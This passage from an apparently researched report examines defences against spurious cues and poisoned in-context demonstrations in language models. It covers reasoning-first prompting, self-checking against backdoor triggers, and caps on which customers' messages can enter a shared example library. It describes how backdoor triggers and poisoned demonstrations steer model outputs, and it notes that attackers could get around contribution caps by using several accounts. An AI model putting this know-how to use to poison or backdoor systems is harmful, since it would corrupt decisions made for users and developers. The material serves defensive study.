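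The resulting model did better than models trained with two standard methods at almost every number of examples. But it had apparently learned to ignore only one feature. When the researchers made the background signal much stronger, the model was right about every bird on its usual background and wrong about every bird on the other one.

Training on a wide range of artificial tasks generalized better. The researchers made these tasks by pairing animal species and copying some features of one into a minority of examples of the other. A model trained on them did well on the original bird photographs, which it had not seen in training, but failed completely on the version with the stronger background. It performed well until the added signal was about 40% as large as the photograph's own representation.

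The method also requires somebody to label the misleading feature in the training data, which is easy in artificial tasks but usually not in real ones. It is uncertain whether the method would work on a large language model reading messages. Critical-CoT, which trains language models to flag false reasoning steps, suggests that training can help against a known kind of attack. Developers would still need to measure how much cues influence the model after training, because Imran and colleagues found that training could make a model mention cues less often without measurably reducing their effect.

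### Whether reasoning first helps

A model that reasons before choosing a label can apply the intended rule explicitly. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) tested this on models that extracted information about patients' circumstances, such as drug use. Llama-70B tended to infer drug use from unrelated facts. For patients who drank alcohol, its error rate was 66.2% with no examples in the prompt. Telling it to reason step by step reduced this to 33.8%, and warning it not to assume drug use without evidence reduced it to about 40.7%. Increasing the number of examples from three to as many as eight also helped, though less than reasoning did.

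The model made these errors without demonstrations, so the habit came from training. The closest evidence on rules picked up from the prompt is Turpin and colleagues' test with the answer "(A)". In that test, reasoning protected Claude 1.0 much better than it protected GPT-3.5, and it sometimes produced a false justification. Reasoning also made most models worse at judging artificial grammars, and BadChain works by corrupting the reasoning.

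Asking a model to check its first answer gave mixed protection in Mo and colleagues' tests of a tampered Llama 3 8B. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 30.7% when the trigger was a sentence and from 98.7% to 38.4% when it was a writing style, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean inputs. The check at least doubles the number of answers the model has to write. The effect of a poisoned prompt may be harder to correct this way, since the misleading demonstrations would still be in the context during the check.

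A developer should therefore judge reasoning by whether it reduces the pattern's influence on paired prompts, not by how sensible it sounds.

### Controlling who can add examples

Ren and colleagues say that users may not fully control the demonstrations in shared prompt templates and agent systems. The message sorter has the same weakness if any customer's message can enter its library. Checking the labels won't help when the labels are correct, so the company also has to control where examples come from.

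One option is to limit how much of the library any one customer can contribute. In the earlier example of random selection, an attacker who contributed 5% of the library could get enough poisoned demonstrations into about one prompt in 450. Capping each customer at 1% would reduce that to about one in 200,000. An attacker could get around the cap with five accounts, and these figures don't apply to a system that retrieves similar messages instead of choosing at random. A limit on how many demonstrations in one prompt can come from the same source would still apply with retrieval, but an attacker could get around it by using multiple accounts.

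The company could also write its own small set of demonstrations and keep customers' messages out of it. This would give ICLShield the trusted examples it needs, but they may become outdated as customers start writing about new problems. If the company does save real messages, it should record who sent each one and when, so that it can remove a suspicious group all at once. A person should check the sorter's labels before they are used in demonstrations, or its mistakes will become examples that support the wrong rule.

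These controls follow from how the attacks work, but none of the experiments on these defences measured how much the controls would reduce an attack's success. The tests of ICLShield and defensive demonstrations used a clean supply of examples that the attacker couldn't contaminate. They also don't show how well the defences would work against an attacker who designed the pattern to survive them, or on the strongest models of late 2026.
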